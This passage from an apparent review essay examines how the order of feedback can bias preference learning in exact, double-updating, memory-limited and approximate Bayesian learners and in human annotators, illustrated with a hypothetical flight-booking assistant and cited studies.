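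The stage of training could also matter. A new reward model might first need clear examples to find the main features, and later need comparisons between similar options to refine its weights. This is consistent with expected information gain, since a question's value depends on what the learner already believes. But the two studies don't clearly fit this explanation, because both selected comparisons using a model that already had preference training, then trained a new reward model on the selected subset. They also differed in subset size, the model that measured the gaps and the test of success. Neither study varied the stage of training while keeping the rest fixed, so this explanation remains untested.

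A single model's score gap can also be the same for two different kinds of close call. Suppose the assistant still gives each preference a 50% probability and scores flights with its average weights, (1, 1). A cheap, slow flight and an expensive, fast one both score 1, so the gap is zero, as it is for two identical flights. Yet the first comparison has an expected gain of 0.47 bits and the second has none. The first is a close call only for the assistant, since a traveller with either preference would find it easy. To tell these cases apart, a developer would need several plausible reward models instead of one. If the models make confident but conflicting predictions about which response is better, a label is likely to be informative, and if they all predict a tie, it probably isn't.

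## When the order of feedback should not matter, and how ambiguity makes it matter

Exact Bayesian updating gives the same result whatever order the feedback comes in, but ambiguous choices can make order matter for other learners. If a learner decides what each ambiguous choice meant as soon as it sees it, and then treats that decision as evidence, the same ten choices can leave it almost certain of either of two preferences, depending on their order.

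### Why exact updating ignores order

For two pieces of feedback, Bayes' rule gives

$$\begin{aligned} P(\theta \mid d_1, d_2) &\propto P(\theta)\,P(d_1 \mid \theta)\,P(d_2 \mid \theta) \\ &= P(\theta)\,P(d_2 \mid \theta)\,P(d_1 \mid \theta) \propto P(\theta \mid d_2, d_1). \end{aligned}$$

The learner multiplies the prior by one likelihood per choice, and the product is the same in any order. In *Commutativity of probabilistic belief revision*, Jacobs (2025) proves this in general form and recommends storing evidence as a multiset, which records how often each item occurred but not when. For a traveller who makes only a few kinds of choice, the learner needs only a count of each kind.

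The argument that order should not matter assumes that the preference stays the same. In an example from Jacobs, two annual bird counts update an estimate of the mix of species in an area, and swapping the years doesn't change the result. That is correct if the mix is stable, but if woodpeckers are spreading, the later count should matter more.

The choices must also be independent of each other once the preference is known. Suppose a traveller often rebooks the previous flight out of habit. Three price choices followed by three time choices may then reflect only two real decisions, whereas six choices that alternate between price and time reflect six. The counts are the same in both cases, so a learner that knew about the habit would also have to consider the order.

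Finally, the learner needs the raw evidence. It can either remember every choice or apply each choice's likelihood exactly as the choice arrives, in which case its current belief is a sufficient summary of the past. It can't replace a choice with an interpretation that depends on what it already believed.

Even some established updating rules depend on order. Jacobs mentions Jeffrey's rule, which handles uncertain evidence by setting a probability to a new value. If an assistant sets its belief in the price preference to 80% after one report and to 40% after the next, it ends at 40%. If the same reports arrive in reverse order, it ends at 80%. An assistant that instead treated each report as a likelihood and multiplied would reach the same belief in either order.

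### Ten choices in two orders

*Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation* (Fryer, Harms and Jackson, 2017) describes a learner that uses its current belief twice. When a signal is ambiguous, the learner labels it as support for whichever answer it currently thinks more likely. It then stores only the label and updates the same belief by Bayes' rule, as if the label were what it had observed. The paper calls this double updating.

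In the flight example, suppose the traveller acts on their main preference in two out of three clear choices. This traveller is less consistent than in the earlier examples, but the arithmetic is simple because each clear choice doubles or halves the odds. In the ambiguous choices, the traveller again takes a flight that is both cheaper and faster, which is equally common under both preferences. The traveller may have had a reason for each of these bookings, but a learner can't tell what it was from the booking.

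The assistant starts with a 55% belief in the price preference. It then sees ten choices, of which three favour price, two favour time and five are ambiguous. The table shows its belief after each trip for two orders of these choices.

| Trip | Mixed order | Belief | Time choices first | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Price | 71% | Time | 38% |
| 2 | Ambiguous, labelled price | 83% | Time | 23% |
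| 3 | Ambiguous, labelled price | 91% | Ambiguous, labelled time | 13% |
| 4 | Time | 83% | Ambiguous, labelled time | 7% |
| 5 | Price | 91% | Ambiguous, labelled time | 4% |
| 6 | Ambiguous, labelled price | 95% | Ambiguous, labelled time | 2% |
| 7 | Price | 98% | Ambiguous, labelled time | 1% |
| 8 | Ambiguous, labelled price | 99% | Price | 2% |
| 9 | Ambiguous, labelled price | 99% | Price | 4% |
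| 10 | Time | 99% | Price | 7% |

In the mixed order, the assistant records eight choices for price and two for time. When the time choices come first, it records three for price and seven for time. An assistant that ignored the ambiguous choices would have counted three choices for price and two for time, and ended at 71% in both orders.

Clear choices have the same effect on the odds wherever they occur. Their order matters because the early ones put the assistant's belief on one side of 50%, which determines how it labels ambiguous feedback until its belief crosses back. A different prior can have the same effect. Using the mixed sequence, Fryer and colleagues show that two learners who start at 75% and 25% move further apart on identical evidence. By the tenth signal, one has reached 99.5% and the other 2%.

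### When belief settles on the wrong answer

More choices might be expected to correct the mistake eventually. Whether they do depends on how many are ambiguous. Suppose the traveller cares mainly about price but the assistant currently believes in the time preference. Its belief moves back towards price only after a clear price choice, because it labels every ambiguous choice as time. If a share $\pi$ of choices is ambiguous and clear choices are right with probability $p$, price choices make up $(1-\pi)p$ of the total. The belief tends to drift further in the wrong direction if this is less than half, which happens when

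$$\pi > \frac{p - \tfrac{1}{2}}{p}.$$

The threshold is 25% when $p$ = 2/3 and 43% at the 88% reliability used earlier. Below the threshold, the assistant always reaches the right answer in the long run, but Fryer and colleagues prove that above it, the assistant has a positive probability of becoming ever more certain of the wrong one.

That probability can be large. Suppose half of all choices are ambiguous and the assistant again starts out 55% sure that the traveller cares mainly about price. It settles on the wrong answer 11% of the time if the traveller does care mainly about price, and 56% of the time if the traveller cares mainly about time. An exact learner with the same prior would almost surely find the right answer in both cases. The small initial lean matters so much because the assistant labels ambiguous choices the same way whether it is 51% or 99% sure. Fryer and colleagues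 note that a more gradual switch between labels around 50% wouldn't qualitatively change their results.

### When every signal is partly open to interpretation

Many kinds of feedback don't divide neatly into clear and ambiguous, so Fryer and colleagues also analyse a learner that estimates a number from noisy signals. The learner moves each signal closer to its current estimate, then averages the adjusted signal with that estimate, so the estimate counts twice.

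Take the case where the prior is as uncertain as a single signal. After $t$ signals $s_1, \dots, s_t$ and a prior estimate $\mu_0$, the learner's estimate is

$$\hat\mu_t = \left[\frac{\mu_0}{2} + \frac{s_1}{6} + \frac{s_2}{12} + \dots + \frac{s_t}{(t+1)(t+2)}\right]\left[1 + \frac{1}{t+1}\right].$$

With ten signals, an exact learner gives the prior and each signal the same weight, about 9%. The double updater gives the prior 55% of the weight, the first signal 18% and the tenth less than 1%, which makes the first signal's weight 22 times the tenth's.

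Suppose an assistant initially estimates that a traveller would pay $50 to save an hour. Five trips then suggest $10 and five suggest $30. An exact learner ends at about $23 whatever the order. The double updater ends at $33 if the low values come first and $40 if the high values come first. Both estimates are too close to $50, and the difference between them is an order effect. The prior's weight never falls below one half, so even unlimited data wouldn't remove its influence. If the true figure were $20, the double updater would settle on $35 on average.

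This version fits the definition of anchoring most closely, since the earliest values always count for more than the evidence warrants. The bias shrinks as signals become more accurate relative to the prior, but it never disappears at any fixed accuracy, so there is no safe range like the one below the ambiguity threshold.

### Misreading clear choices

*First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) presents an older model in which order can matter even when signals are unambiguous. The learner always reads a signal correctly if it supports their current belief, but misreads a contradicting signal as support with a fixed probability $q$, without being aware of this. An assistant that already believed the traveller cared most about price would sometimes see them pay $200 extra to save two hours and record it as a choice for the lower price.

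When $q$ is 1, the first signal determines everything. For smaller values, Rabin and Schrag calculate how often a learner that starts at 50% becomes permanently certain of the wrong answer:

| Chance of misreading a contrary signal | Signals 60% reliable | Signals 67% reliable | Signals 75% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| 33% | 26% | 12% | 0% |
| 50% | 34% | 24% | 13% |
| 75% | 38% | 31% | 22% |

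The risk begins when $q > 1 - 1/(2p)$, which is the ambiguity threshold from double updating written another way. The two models give the same threshold because an ambiguous signal that hides a contrary one has the same effect as a contrary signal that the learner misreads.

If an experimenter removed the ambiguous choices, double updating would produce no order effect, but Rabin and Schrag's learner would still misread clear evidence. Rabin and Schrag expect less bias when feedback is objective, such as answers to multiple-choice questions, which suggests that ambiguity matters in practice even though their formula leaves it out. They also consider a learner that overlooks contrary signals instead of misreading them, and expect the same qualitative results.

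Early evidence also counts for more when a learner stops paying attention to all new evidence once it feels sure. This learner's confidence then stays the same, whereas a learner that misreads evidence becomes more confident as contrary evidence arrives. Ignoring new evidence can even be sensible if looking at it takes effort.

Rabin and Schrag's learner can also be underconfident. Suppose it starts out thinking a preference for price and a preference for time are equally likely, signals are 67% reliable, and it misreads half of the signals that contradict its current belief. It remembers three choices for price and two for time, so it puts the probability of a price preference at 67%. If it remembers the price choices as coming first, two of them may have been misread time choices, and an outsider who knows about the bias should put the probability at only 44%. If it remembers the time choices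 as coming first, it registered price choices despite a bias towards time, and the outsider should put the probability at 76%. So someone who changed their mind recently may have better reasons for the new belief than they realize.

Overconfidence is more common because a learner has usually held its current belief for most of the time it was collecting evidence. The learner is still right more often than not about which answer is more likely.

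### Interpreting with a prior is not the mistake

Interpreting unclear evidence in light of existing beliefs can be reasonable. Rabin and Schrag give the example of a teacher reading an unclear exam answer. If the student has done well before, the teacher can reasonably suspect that the student understood the question. The mistake is to give the answer a high grade on that basis and later cite the grade as further evidence that the student is good.

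*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that two exact learners can draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence when its meaning depends on something else they don't know. In its example, a high cholesterol reading points to one disease if the patient's blood sugar is low and to another if it is high. Two doctors who expect different blood sugar levels should then update in opposite directions, even though they agree on how the diseases work.

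Ambiguous feedback doesn't have to produce an order effect, as a flight example shows. A traveller chooses a $200 fare over a $240 fare for a flight of the same duration. The $240 fare includes a checked bag, which costs $70 extra with the $200 fare. Someone who cares about price would choose the $200 fare two times in three if they had no bag to check, but one time in three if they had one. Someone who cares only about time would choose at random. Suppose an assistant starts with a 50% probability that the traveller cares about price. After seeing the choice, it should move to 56% if it thinks there is a 10% chance that the traveller has a bag to check, or to 42% if it thinks the chance is 90%.

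If both assistants now learn that the traveller had a bag, exact updating takes them to 40%, as it would have if they had learned about the bag first. To update this way, an assistant must track the bag and the preference together, so that learning about one can change its conclusion about the other. An assistant that had stored only "chose the cheaper flight" could not correct its earlier conclusion.

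Two learners can read the same choice differently without either being biased. Fryer and colleagues acknowledge this about their own online experiment, in which people's prior beliefs were related to how they read research summaries. They say the result rules out exact updating on a single question, but doesn't rule out exact updating within some richer set of beliefs.

### Acting now and learning later

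Labelling an ambiguous choice can be useful when the learner has to act on it. Suppose the assistant can offer either a discount or faster airport security after each booking, and the right offer depends on the reason for that booking. If the assistant is 90% sure of the price preference, the probability that price was the reason for an ambiguous booking is 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/3, or 63%, so offering the discount is better than guessing at random.

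Fryer and colleagues study a learner that must make such a guess every time, gets no feedback on whether it was right, and remembers only its guesses. Always following its current belief is close to the best it can do if it cares mostly about the near future, or if it starts out nearly certain and so doesn't expect to learn much. But a patient learner loses more from settling on a wrong answer than it gains from a few good early guesses.

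Their remedy for a patient learner has two stages. The learner first labels ambiguous signals by tossing a coin, then, after a fixed number of periods, starts labelling them according to its belief. With enough patience and a long enough first stage, its expected payoff gets arbitrarily close to that of a learner that knew the right answer from the start.

Labelling ambiguous choices by coin toss works because the errors don't depend on the current belief, so they cancel out over time while the clear signals accumulate. In the ten-choice example, five coin tosses could leave the assistant's belief anywhere from 7% to 99%, but each result has the same probability in either order. If half of all choices are ambiguous, an assistant that tosses a coin would still favour the wrong preference about one time in 20 after 100 trips, and about one time in 100 after 200. Few travellers book that many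 flights, and ignoring the ambiguous choices would bring the error below one in 100 after 100 trips, because the assistant wouldn't be adding noise to the record.

The learner doesn't have to toss a coin for every ambiguous signal. It could interpret most of them in line with its belief and the rest against it. If half of all signals are ambiguous and clear signals are right two thirds of the time, the learner still learns the truth in the long run if it follows its belief on fewer than two thirds of the ambiguous ones. Fryer and colleagues also suggest a version with no fixed schedule, where the learner tosses a coin until its belief is close enough to 0% or 100%.

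Postponing the labels removes the order effect but may leave the learner overconfident. Suppose the assistant sets the five ambiguous choices aside, reaches 71% confidence from the clear ones, and then labels all five as price choices. If it counts those labels as evidence, it ends at 99% in either order. Over many trips this does little harm, because the clear choices will almost certainly have led the assistant to favour the correct preference before it interprets the rest. After only ten trips, though, the assistant is far too confident, and reordering the choices wouldn't reveal the problem.

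A learner that can store its guesses separately from its evidence doesn't face this trade-off. It can offer the discount because the traveller probably cares about price, and leave its belief at 71%. This is easy for a computer program in principle. But an assistant that saves a note like "prefers low fares" after each booking, and later treats the note as a new observation, would be counting the same booking twice.

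### Limited memory and approximate updating

A learner's conclusion may also depend on the order of feedback because the learner can't store a precise belief. Fryer and colleagues describe work by Hellman and Cover (1970) and Wilson (2014) on learners with a fixed number of memory states, ranked by how strongly they favour one answer. Suppose an assistant has five levels, from "surely time" to "surely price", and starts in the middle. Each choice the user makes moves it one level towards time or price, unless it is already at that end.

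The assistant shows a recency effect. If four price choices come first, it reaches the top after two, and the other two don't move it. Two time choices then bring it back to the middle. If the two time choices come first, it falls to the bottom, and the four price choices then lift it to the top.

But the near-optimal rules in this work make the learner leave the extreme levels only rarely. If the assistant leaves an extreme on only one contrary choice in ten, it will still be at the top level 81% of the time when the price choices come first, and at the bottom level 66% of the time when the time choices come first, so the same five levels now produce primacy. Unlike double updating, this kind of memory can't trap the learner forever, because some run of contrary evidence will eventually move it.

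Approximate Bayesian updating can cause a milder problem. Assumed-density filtering processes the data once, and after each item it replaces the exact belief with a simpler one, such as a single bell curve. *Expectation Propagation for approximate Bayesian inference* (2013) applies this method to data in which some observations are irrelevant clutter. The method uses its current estimate to assess whether each observation is clutter, so the result depends on the order of the data.

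For example, an assistant might start with an estimate of $40 for an hour of the traveller's time, with a standard deviation of $20. It assumes that half of all signals are genuine, with a standard deviation of $10 around the true value, and that the rest are stray values with a standard deviation of $50 around $40. It then sees signals of $20 and $80. The assistant gives the $80 a 38% chance of being genuine if it comes first, but only 10% if it comes after the $20. The final estimate is $39 when the $80 comes first and $34 when it comes second, while exact updating gives $38 in either order. The approximation fails because the exact belief after one signal has two parts, one for a genuine signal and one for a stray, and a single bell curve can't represent both.

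*On Expectation Propagation and the Probabilistic Editor in some simple mixture problems* (2026) contrasts this with expectation propagation, which can go through the data more than once. It also notes that one-pass methods often behave well as data accumulates, so an order effect caused by approximation may fade, while one caused by double updating would persist. Going back over old evidence helps only if the learner still has it. It could make things worse if the learner reinterprets every past signal to fit its current belief. Rabin and Schrag point out that, in their model, this would increase overconfidence.

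### When the order is itself evidence

Suppose the traveller has a 10% chance of switching between the price and time preferences after each trip, and the assistant knows this. The table compares how several assistants would end up after the same ten choices.

| How the assistant learns | Mixed order | Time choices first |
|---|---|---|
| Exact updating, fixed preference | 71% | 71% |
| Labels ambiguous choices at once and counts the labels | 99% | 7% |
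| Labels them after all the clear choices and counts the labels | 99% | 99% |
| Exact updating, preference may change | 45% | 82% |

The assistant that allows for change is more confident in the price preference when the price choices come last, the opposite of what double updating produces. *A Statistical Framework for Learning Preferences from the Past* (2026) says that changing trends, outside influences and shifting interests alter what people want in many real applications, and calls accounting for such change a natural extension of its model.

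A person's behaviour can also change while their preference stays fixed, because they are still learning how to get what they want. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) gives an example with two actions that each produce an apple or a banana at random, though the person doesn't know the result is random. They try one action, get a banana, and switch to the other, which produces an apple. The switch suggests that they don't like bananas. If the same two events happen in the opposite order, the person switches after getting an apple, which suggests that they don't like apples. Someone who knew that the actions made no difference would choose between them at random, and their choices would reveal nothing about which fruit they prefer.

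Giles and Chan tested how much such changes can reveal, using four reward functions related by potential shaping. Potential shaping alters a reward function without altering which behaviour is best. A simulated demonstrator with settled behaviour acted identically under all four, so 500 demonstrations gave no information about which was correct. A demonstrator that was still learning acted differently depending on the reward, and when its choices were fairly consistent, the observer became almost certain of the correct reward function. In other simulations, learners were more informative than settled demonstrators when both were erratic, but less so when both were consistent.

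But the observer has to know that the person is learning. One test used a small grid world with 25 possible reward functions, each with a prior probability of 4%. When the observer wrongly assumed that a learning demonstrator had settled behaviour, the probability it gave to the true reward was barely above 4% after 181 demonstrations. Assuming that a settled demonstrator was still learning was about as harmful. Getting the details of the learning process wrong mattered less. In one set of runs, the observer still gave the true reward a probability of at least 20% under most of the settings it might have assumed.

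The early demonstrations misled the observer most when it assumed the demonstrator's behaviour had already settled, which supports the common approach of letting people practise before recording them. The demonstrators were all simulated and followed known learning rules, so real people may be harder to model. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves guarantees for several methods of inferring a person's preferences when their behaviour improves in specified ways, and shows that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

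Early answers also matter when they determine the next question. If a traveller accidentally picks the expensive flight in the first comparison, an assistant that chooses its own questions may ask different ones afterwards. Exact updating still interprets each answer correctly, but the assistant ends up with different evidence. Rabin and Schrag discuss people's tendency to ask questions whose answers will probably fit their hypothesis whether or not it is true. Similarly, an assistant that has inferred that the traveller prefers cheap flights might keep proposing flights that are both cheap and fast, and the traveller would keep accepting. This wastes questions, and if the assistant counts each acceptance as confirmation, it grows more confident without learning anything.

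The method in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) gives early answers even more influence. It trains a reward model on an initial set of comparisons, records how the model's weights move during training, and keeps only the main directions of that movement. Later answers can change the weights only along those directions. If the initial comparisons never involved travel time, the retained directions might not let the model represent a preference about it properly, however informative the later answers were. After the initial training, the method picks each new question using its current belief and updates that belief with an extended Kalman filter, an approximation that treats the model as linear around the current estimate.

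To test for order effects in a learner that chooses its own questions, an experimenter would have to record one complete set of questions and answers and replay it in several orders. For this method, some replays should also keep the initial set fixed, to separate the effect of the chosen directions from that of the later sequence.

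## Order effects in people who infer or state preferences

People who infer what someone else wants may give early or late evidence more weight than it deserves. People's answers about their own preferences may also depend on earlier questions, which would change the feedback before any learner sees it.

### First impressions

In *Forming Impressions of Personality* (1946), the psychologist Solomon Asch reported the classic experiments on order effects. One group heard a person described as intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn and envious. Another group heard the same six words in reverse and formed a less favourable impression, a difference known as a primacy effect.

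Asch thought the first words changed what the later ones meant. "Critical" can suggest good judgement in someone intelligent and spite in someone envious. A double updater does something similar when it labels an ambiguous choice to fit its current belief. But people may also pay less attention as a list goes on, which would produce primacy even if every word had a fixed meaning. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations using a list that mixes clear and ambiguous traits.

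### When later evidence counts for more

Other experiments found recency instead. Hogarth and Einhorn tried to explain the conflict in *Order Effects in Belief Updating* (1992), where they argue that the result depends on how long and complex the evidence is and on when people have to give a judgement. In their model, someone who reports a belief after every item adjusts it in proportion to the room it has left to move. A simplified version, for a belief $B$ between 0 and 1 and an item of strength $e$, is

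$$B_{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} B + e\,(1 - B) & \text{if the item supports the belief,} \\ B - e\,B & \text{if it contradicts the belief.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a traveller prefers low prices, then sees the traveller make one choice that favours price and one that favours time, each with a strength of 0.5. If the price choice comes first, their belief rises to 75% and then falls to 37.5%. If the time choice comes first, it falls to 25% and then rises to 62.5%. The later choice has the larger effect because the first leaves the belief further to move in the opposite direction.

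The same model predicts primacy when people see a short, simple series and judge only once, at the end, because they form an impression from the first items and then adjust it once for all the rest. Asking someone after every trip what the traveller wants could therefore change what they conclude after the last trip. The model also predicts primacy for long series, because people become less sensitive to new evidence, and recency for short series of complex items.

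Studies of how people learn about causes have also found both effects. In a typical experiment, a medicine seems to cause a symptom in the first half and prevent it in the second, or the other way round, so the average effect is zero. Rottman and Zhang (2025), in *Learning about causal relations that change over time*, cite many studies where final judgements leaned towards the first half and several where they leaned towards the second. The effects were typically small, so people probably did not entirely ignore or forget the other half.

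These experiments can help show how people store evidence. If people kept a count of each kind of event, order would have no effect. If they kept only a running estimate and moved it part of the way towards each new event, the latest events would count most. For example, a learner could score a price choice as +1 and a time choice as −1, start with an estimate of 0, and move it 30% of the way towards each choice. The estimate would end at −0.69 after five price choices followed by five time choices, and at +0.69 after the reverse order. If people instead recalled individual events, their judgements would depend on which events came to mind and which ones they thought relevant.

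Some evidence suggests that primacy depends on working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. Rottman and Zhang report that people with better working memory show slightly more primacy, and that giving people something else to remember shifts their judgements towards recency. One explanation is that people use working memory to form and keep an early hypothesis, and update a running estimate instead when they can't.

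Almost all of this research studies learning over a few minutes, but people usually learn what a friend or customer likes over weeks. Rottman and Zhang therefore used mobile phones to spread 24 learning events over a longer period, and compared this with learning in a short session. They found that people could notice when a cause was becoming stronger or weaker. People could not do this using only simple counts or a standard running estimate, because these don't include when events happened.

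If people can notice change, they may sometimes favour recent evidence deliberately. Rottman and Zhang describe a study by Matute and colleagues in which participants roughly averaged all the evidence when judging how strong a cause was, but relied more on recent evidence when predicting what would happen next. Both approaches can be sensible, because someone who thinks a traveller's preferences have changed should give different answers to "what has this traveller usually wanted?" and "which flight will they take tomorrow?"

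### Using one's own tastes as a prior

People usually start with some idea of what someone else wants. Tarantola, Kumaran and colleagues (2017), in *Prior preferences beneficially influence social and non-social learning*, studied how people's own tastes affect what they learn about another person's. Hungry participants first bid on snacks, then tried to learn which snack a partner had chosen from each of 20 pairs. They saw each pair 30 times, and after each answer the screen showed the partner's actual choice 80% of the time and the other snack the rest of the time.

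The 31 participants made more errors when the partner's taste differed from their own. The gap was largest at the start but remained in the last ten rounds for each pair, when performance had stopped improving. They also answered faster when the answer matched their own taste.

Participants had good reason to start from their own taste, since they shared their partner's preference on about 62% of trials, which gives odds of roughly 1.6 to 1 that the partner preferred the same snack. But one piece of feedback that is right 80% of the time gives odds of 4 to 1, enough to outweigh that starting assumption. After 20 rounds, with 16 correct signals and four wrong ones, an exact learner would have odds of about 17 million to one in favour of the right snack. Even someone who began 99% sure that their partner shared their taste would have changed their mind long before then.

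The prior of an exact learner therefore cannot explain the late errors. Tarantola and colleagues compared models in which a person's own taste affected what they believed at the start, how they turned a belief into an answer, or both. The model with both effects predicted the data best. In that model, people gather noisy evidence on each trial until they have enough to answer, but they start closer to the answer that matches their own taste. A person could know which snack the partner prefers and still sometimes pick their own favourite. An experimenter who looked only at the answers might wrongly conclude that the person's belief had failed to update.

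Another 30 participants did the same task without being told that they were learning someone's choices. Their own tastes had similar effects, so the bias isn't specific to thinking about other people. The group that knew about the partner did better before seeing any feedback, apparently because they also considered which snacks were popular. In simulations, learners with the biases that Tarantola and colleagues measured did better on average than neutral ones. The experiment shows how a prior affects preference inference, but it didn't compare different orders of the same feedback.

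### Reading unclear evidence to fit a belief

Fryer and colleagues tested whether people interpret evidence in line with what they already believe, as their double-updating model assumes. They asked 608 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk whether the death penalty deters murder and whether human activity causes rising temperatures. For each question, participants rated their belief from −8 to +8, read six short summaries of real research, rated which way each summary pointed, and rated their belief again. In a pilot, other people had rated two of the summaries on each question as clearly in favour, two as clearly against and two as in the middle.

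People with stronger prior beliefs rated the evidence as more supportive of those beliefs. Going from one end of the belief scale to the other shifted a rating by up to 0.8 standard deviations. The table gives the estimated effects in points on the rating scale.

| Summaries | Shift in rating between the two extreme beliefs, climate | Shift in rating between the two extreme beliefs, death penalty |
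|---|---|---|
| Clearly in favour | 2.1 points | 1.3 points |
| Clearly against | 1.1 points | 1.4 points |
| Unclear | 1.3 points | 0.8 points |

Prior beliefs affected ratings of unclear summaries no more than ratings of clear ones, even though unclear summaries should have left the most room for interpretation. Fryer and colleagues note that one point in the middle of the scale may not mean the same as one point near the end, which makes these results hard to compare. They also found signs that people gave the most biased ratings to summaries that supported their view and rated contrary summaries more accurately. Rabin and Schrag's model assumes the opposite, but Fryer and colleagues warn that they may have had too little data to test this.

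An exact learner may also use its prior to interpret unclear evidence, so these ratings alone don't show a mistake. Unlike exact learning, double updating predicts that beliefs will move further apart after people read the same balanced evidence. The spread of beliefs grew significantly for climate change but not for the death penalty. On each question, 33% of participants ended further from the average final belief than they had started, and 55% did so on at least one question. But people rarely give exactly the same answer twice, and random variation alone would move some of them outwards. Measuring that variation would require a group that answered both times without reading anything in between.

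The experiment didn't vary the order or balance of the evidence, and both questions were about facts. It supports one step of the double-updating model, that prior beliefs affect interpretation, but it can't show that early feedback changes how people interpret later feedback.

Interpreting ambiguous results in line with current beliefs might also help people learn. Bhui (2022) tested this with a task in which participants learned about rewards from partial information about each outcome. A Bayesian model that fills in missing information from current beliefs explained their choices and stated beliefs better than more traditional learning models.

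### Early advice and unclear advice

The closest test of the double-updating model's predictions about order uses financial advice. In *Learning and Confirmation Bias* (Agnew, Bateman and colleagues, 2018), participants watched videos of two advisers discussing four financial topics. On each topic, one adviser gave good advice and the other bad, and the participant chose between them. The researchers varied the order of the topics and which adviser was right on each, giving 24 sequences for each adviser.

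A novice may be unable to judge advice that is clearly wrong to someone who knows about investing. In the model, such advice is an ambiguous signal about the adviser.

Suppose a client starts 50% sure that an adviser is good. They recognize good advice on one topic and bad advice on another, and can't judge the two topics in between. If each clear signal is right 75% of the time, an exact learner would end at 50% whichever signal came first. The table shows what a double updater would believe after each topic.

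| | After topic 1 | After topic 2 | After topic 3 | After topic 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, unclear, unclear, bad | 75% | 90% | 96% | 90% |
| Bad, unclear, unclear, good | 25% | 10% | 4% | 10% |

Agnew and colleagues found that almost two thirds of participants made choices consistent with a limited-memory account, in which people assume unclear advice is good when it comes from the adviser they prefer. In an earlier experiment, the same group found that when advisers agreed with clients on easy questions early on, clients later saw them as more trustworthy and competent and were more likely to accept their advice on hard topics.

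An exact learner and a double updater would both choose a trusted adviser on an unclear topic, so that choice alone isn't evidence of double updating. They should differ when clear evidence against the adviser arrives afterwards. In the example above, the exact learner would be indifferent between trusting and not trusting the adviser after the fourth topic, while the double updater would still be 90% confident in the adviser. Four topics give few chances to observe this difference in each participant, so a choice pattern that fits the limited-memory account may be weak evidence about how that person learns.

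First impressions also seem to persist among professionals. In *First Impression Bias*, Hirshleifer, Lourie and colleagues (2021) studied equity analysts, who forecast companies' earnings. Analysts went on to issue optimistic forecasts for firms that had done particularly well in the year before the analyst started following them, and pessimistic forecasts for firms that had done particularly badly. The negative impressions had larger and longer-lasting effects. But the starting dates were not randomly assigned, so analysts who took on a firm after a good year may already have been more optimistic about it.

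### Preferences that form during the questions

Many psychologists argue that people often construct a preference when they have to give an answer, unlike the traveller so far, who has had one before anyone asks. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this research to chatbot training. One of their examples is the preference reversal, in which someone chooses option A over option B but gives B the higher rating. Different questions bring different considerations to mind, and the person uses whichever seem relevant at the time.

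In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked people whether they would buy various products at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then asked for the most they would pay. People with high numbers offered more, although the numbers were unrelated to the products. Yet the offers were sensible relative to each other, since people generally offered more for the better of two similar products.

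The same thing could happen when an assistant asks travellers what their time is worth. One traveller is first asked "would you pay $20 to save an hour?" and later offers $30 for one hour and $55 for two. Another is first asked the same question with $90, and later offers $70 and $130. Each traveller's answers are consistent, so checking them for contradictions would not reveal the influence of the first question. How much this matters depends on the size of the effect, which is disputed. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis repeated the procedure with ordinary goods in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012) and found only very weak anchoring.

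If early questions affect later answers, exact updating doesn't prevent order effects, because the traveller would have answered differently if the questions had come in another order. Testing for this requires asking the questions again in a different order, since replaying the recorded answers can't reveal it.

### The order of labels

Some of the clearest evidence on order effects comes from data annotators. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues in which annotators judged whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. Annotators marked 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first, but 39.3% when it came second. The share they marked as offensive barely changed, at 35.4% and 33.8%. When both questions appeared on one screen, the figures were 41.3% for hate speech and 40.0% for offensive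 language.

Annotators' judgements of a tweet also depend on where it appears in a long session. An abstract for Destatis' *Conference on Foundations and Advances of Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (2024) describes an experiment that randomly grouped tweets into ordered batches of 50. In all five versions of the task, annotators were less likely to mark a tweet as hateful or offensive when it came later in the batch. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck et al., 2024) also finds that judgements change with the order in which annotators see the items.

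Annotators might mark fewer tweets as offensive over time because they get tired, or because reading many offensive tweets raises their threshold, and the falling rate doesn't show which. The effect isn't quite primacy or recency as defined earlier, because annotators judge each tweet separately rather than combining them into one final judgement, but it can still mislead a model trained on the labels. If every annotator sees a batch in the same order, the tweets near the end will look milder than they are, however many annotators are added. Giving each annotator a different random order turns the effect into noise that averages out across people.

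An annotator's standards may also shift because they are learning what they want. Shankar and colleagues called this problem criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), after studying developers who graded language model outputs. The developers needed criteria to grade the outputs, but often worked them out only by grading. For example, someone may accept several long summaries before an especially tedious one makes them realize that they care about length.

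If criteria drift means that an annotator's later labels reflect a better understanding of what they want, a learner should trust those labels more, and anchoring on the early ones would preserve standards the annotator has abandoned. If the later labels reflect fatigue, the learner should trust them less. A developer can distinguish these cases by asking annotators to regrade some early items after a break. They should give the same answers as before if they were only tired, but not if they have revised their criteria.

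### Choices that people don't recognize

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people remember which response they have just chosen. The study adapted choice-blindness experiments, in which researchers secretly swap what a person chose for what they rejected. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses. After some choices, participants saw only one response, under a heading saying they had selected it, and were asked why it was better. On four trials per person, it was the response they had rejected.

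Participants detected 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of the swaps they saw. In the original experiments with photographs of faces, people noticed 13% of swaps at the time. The table shows what Wu's participants wrote when justifying the swapped choices.

| Justification | Share of swapped trials |
|---|---|
| Said the response was not the one they had chosen | 9.0% |
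| Described the response they had originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Described the swapped response | 21.0% |
| Too vague to match to either response | 35.5% |

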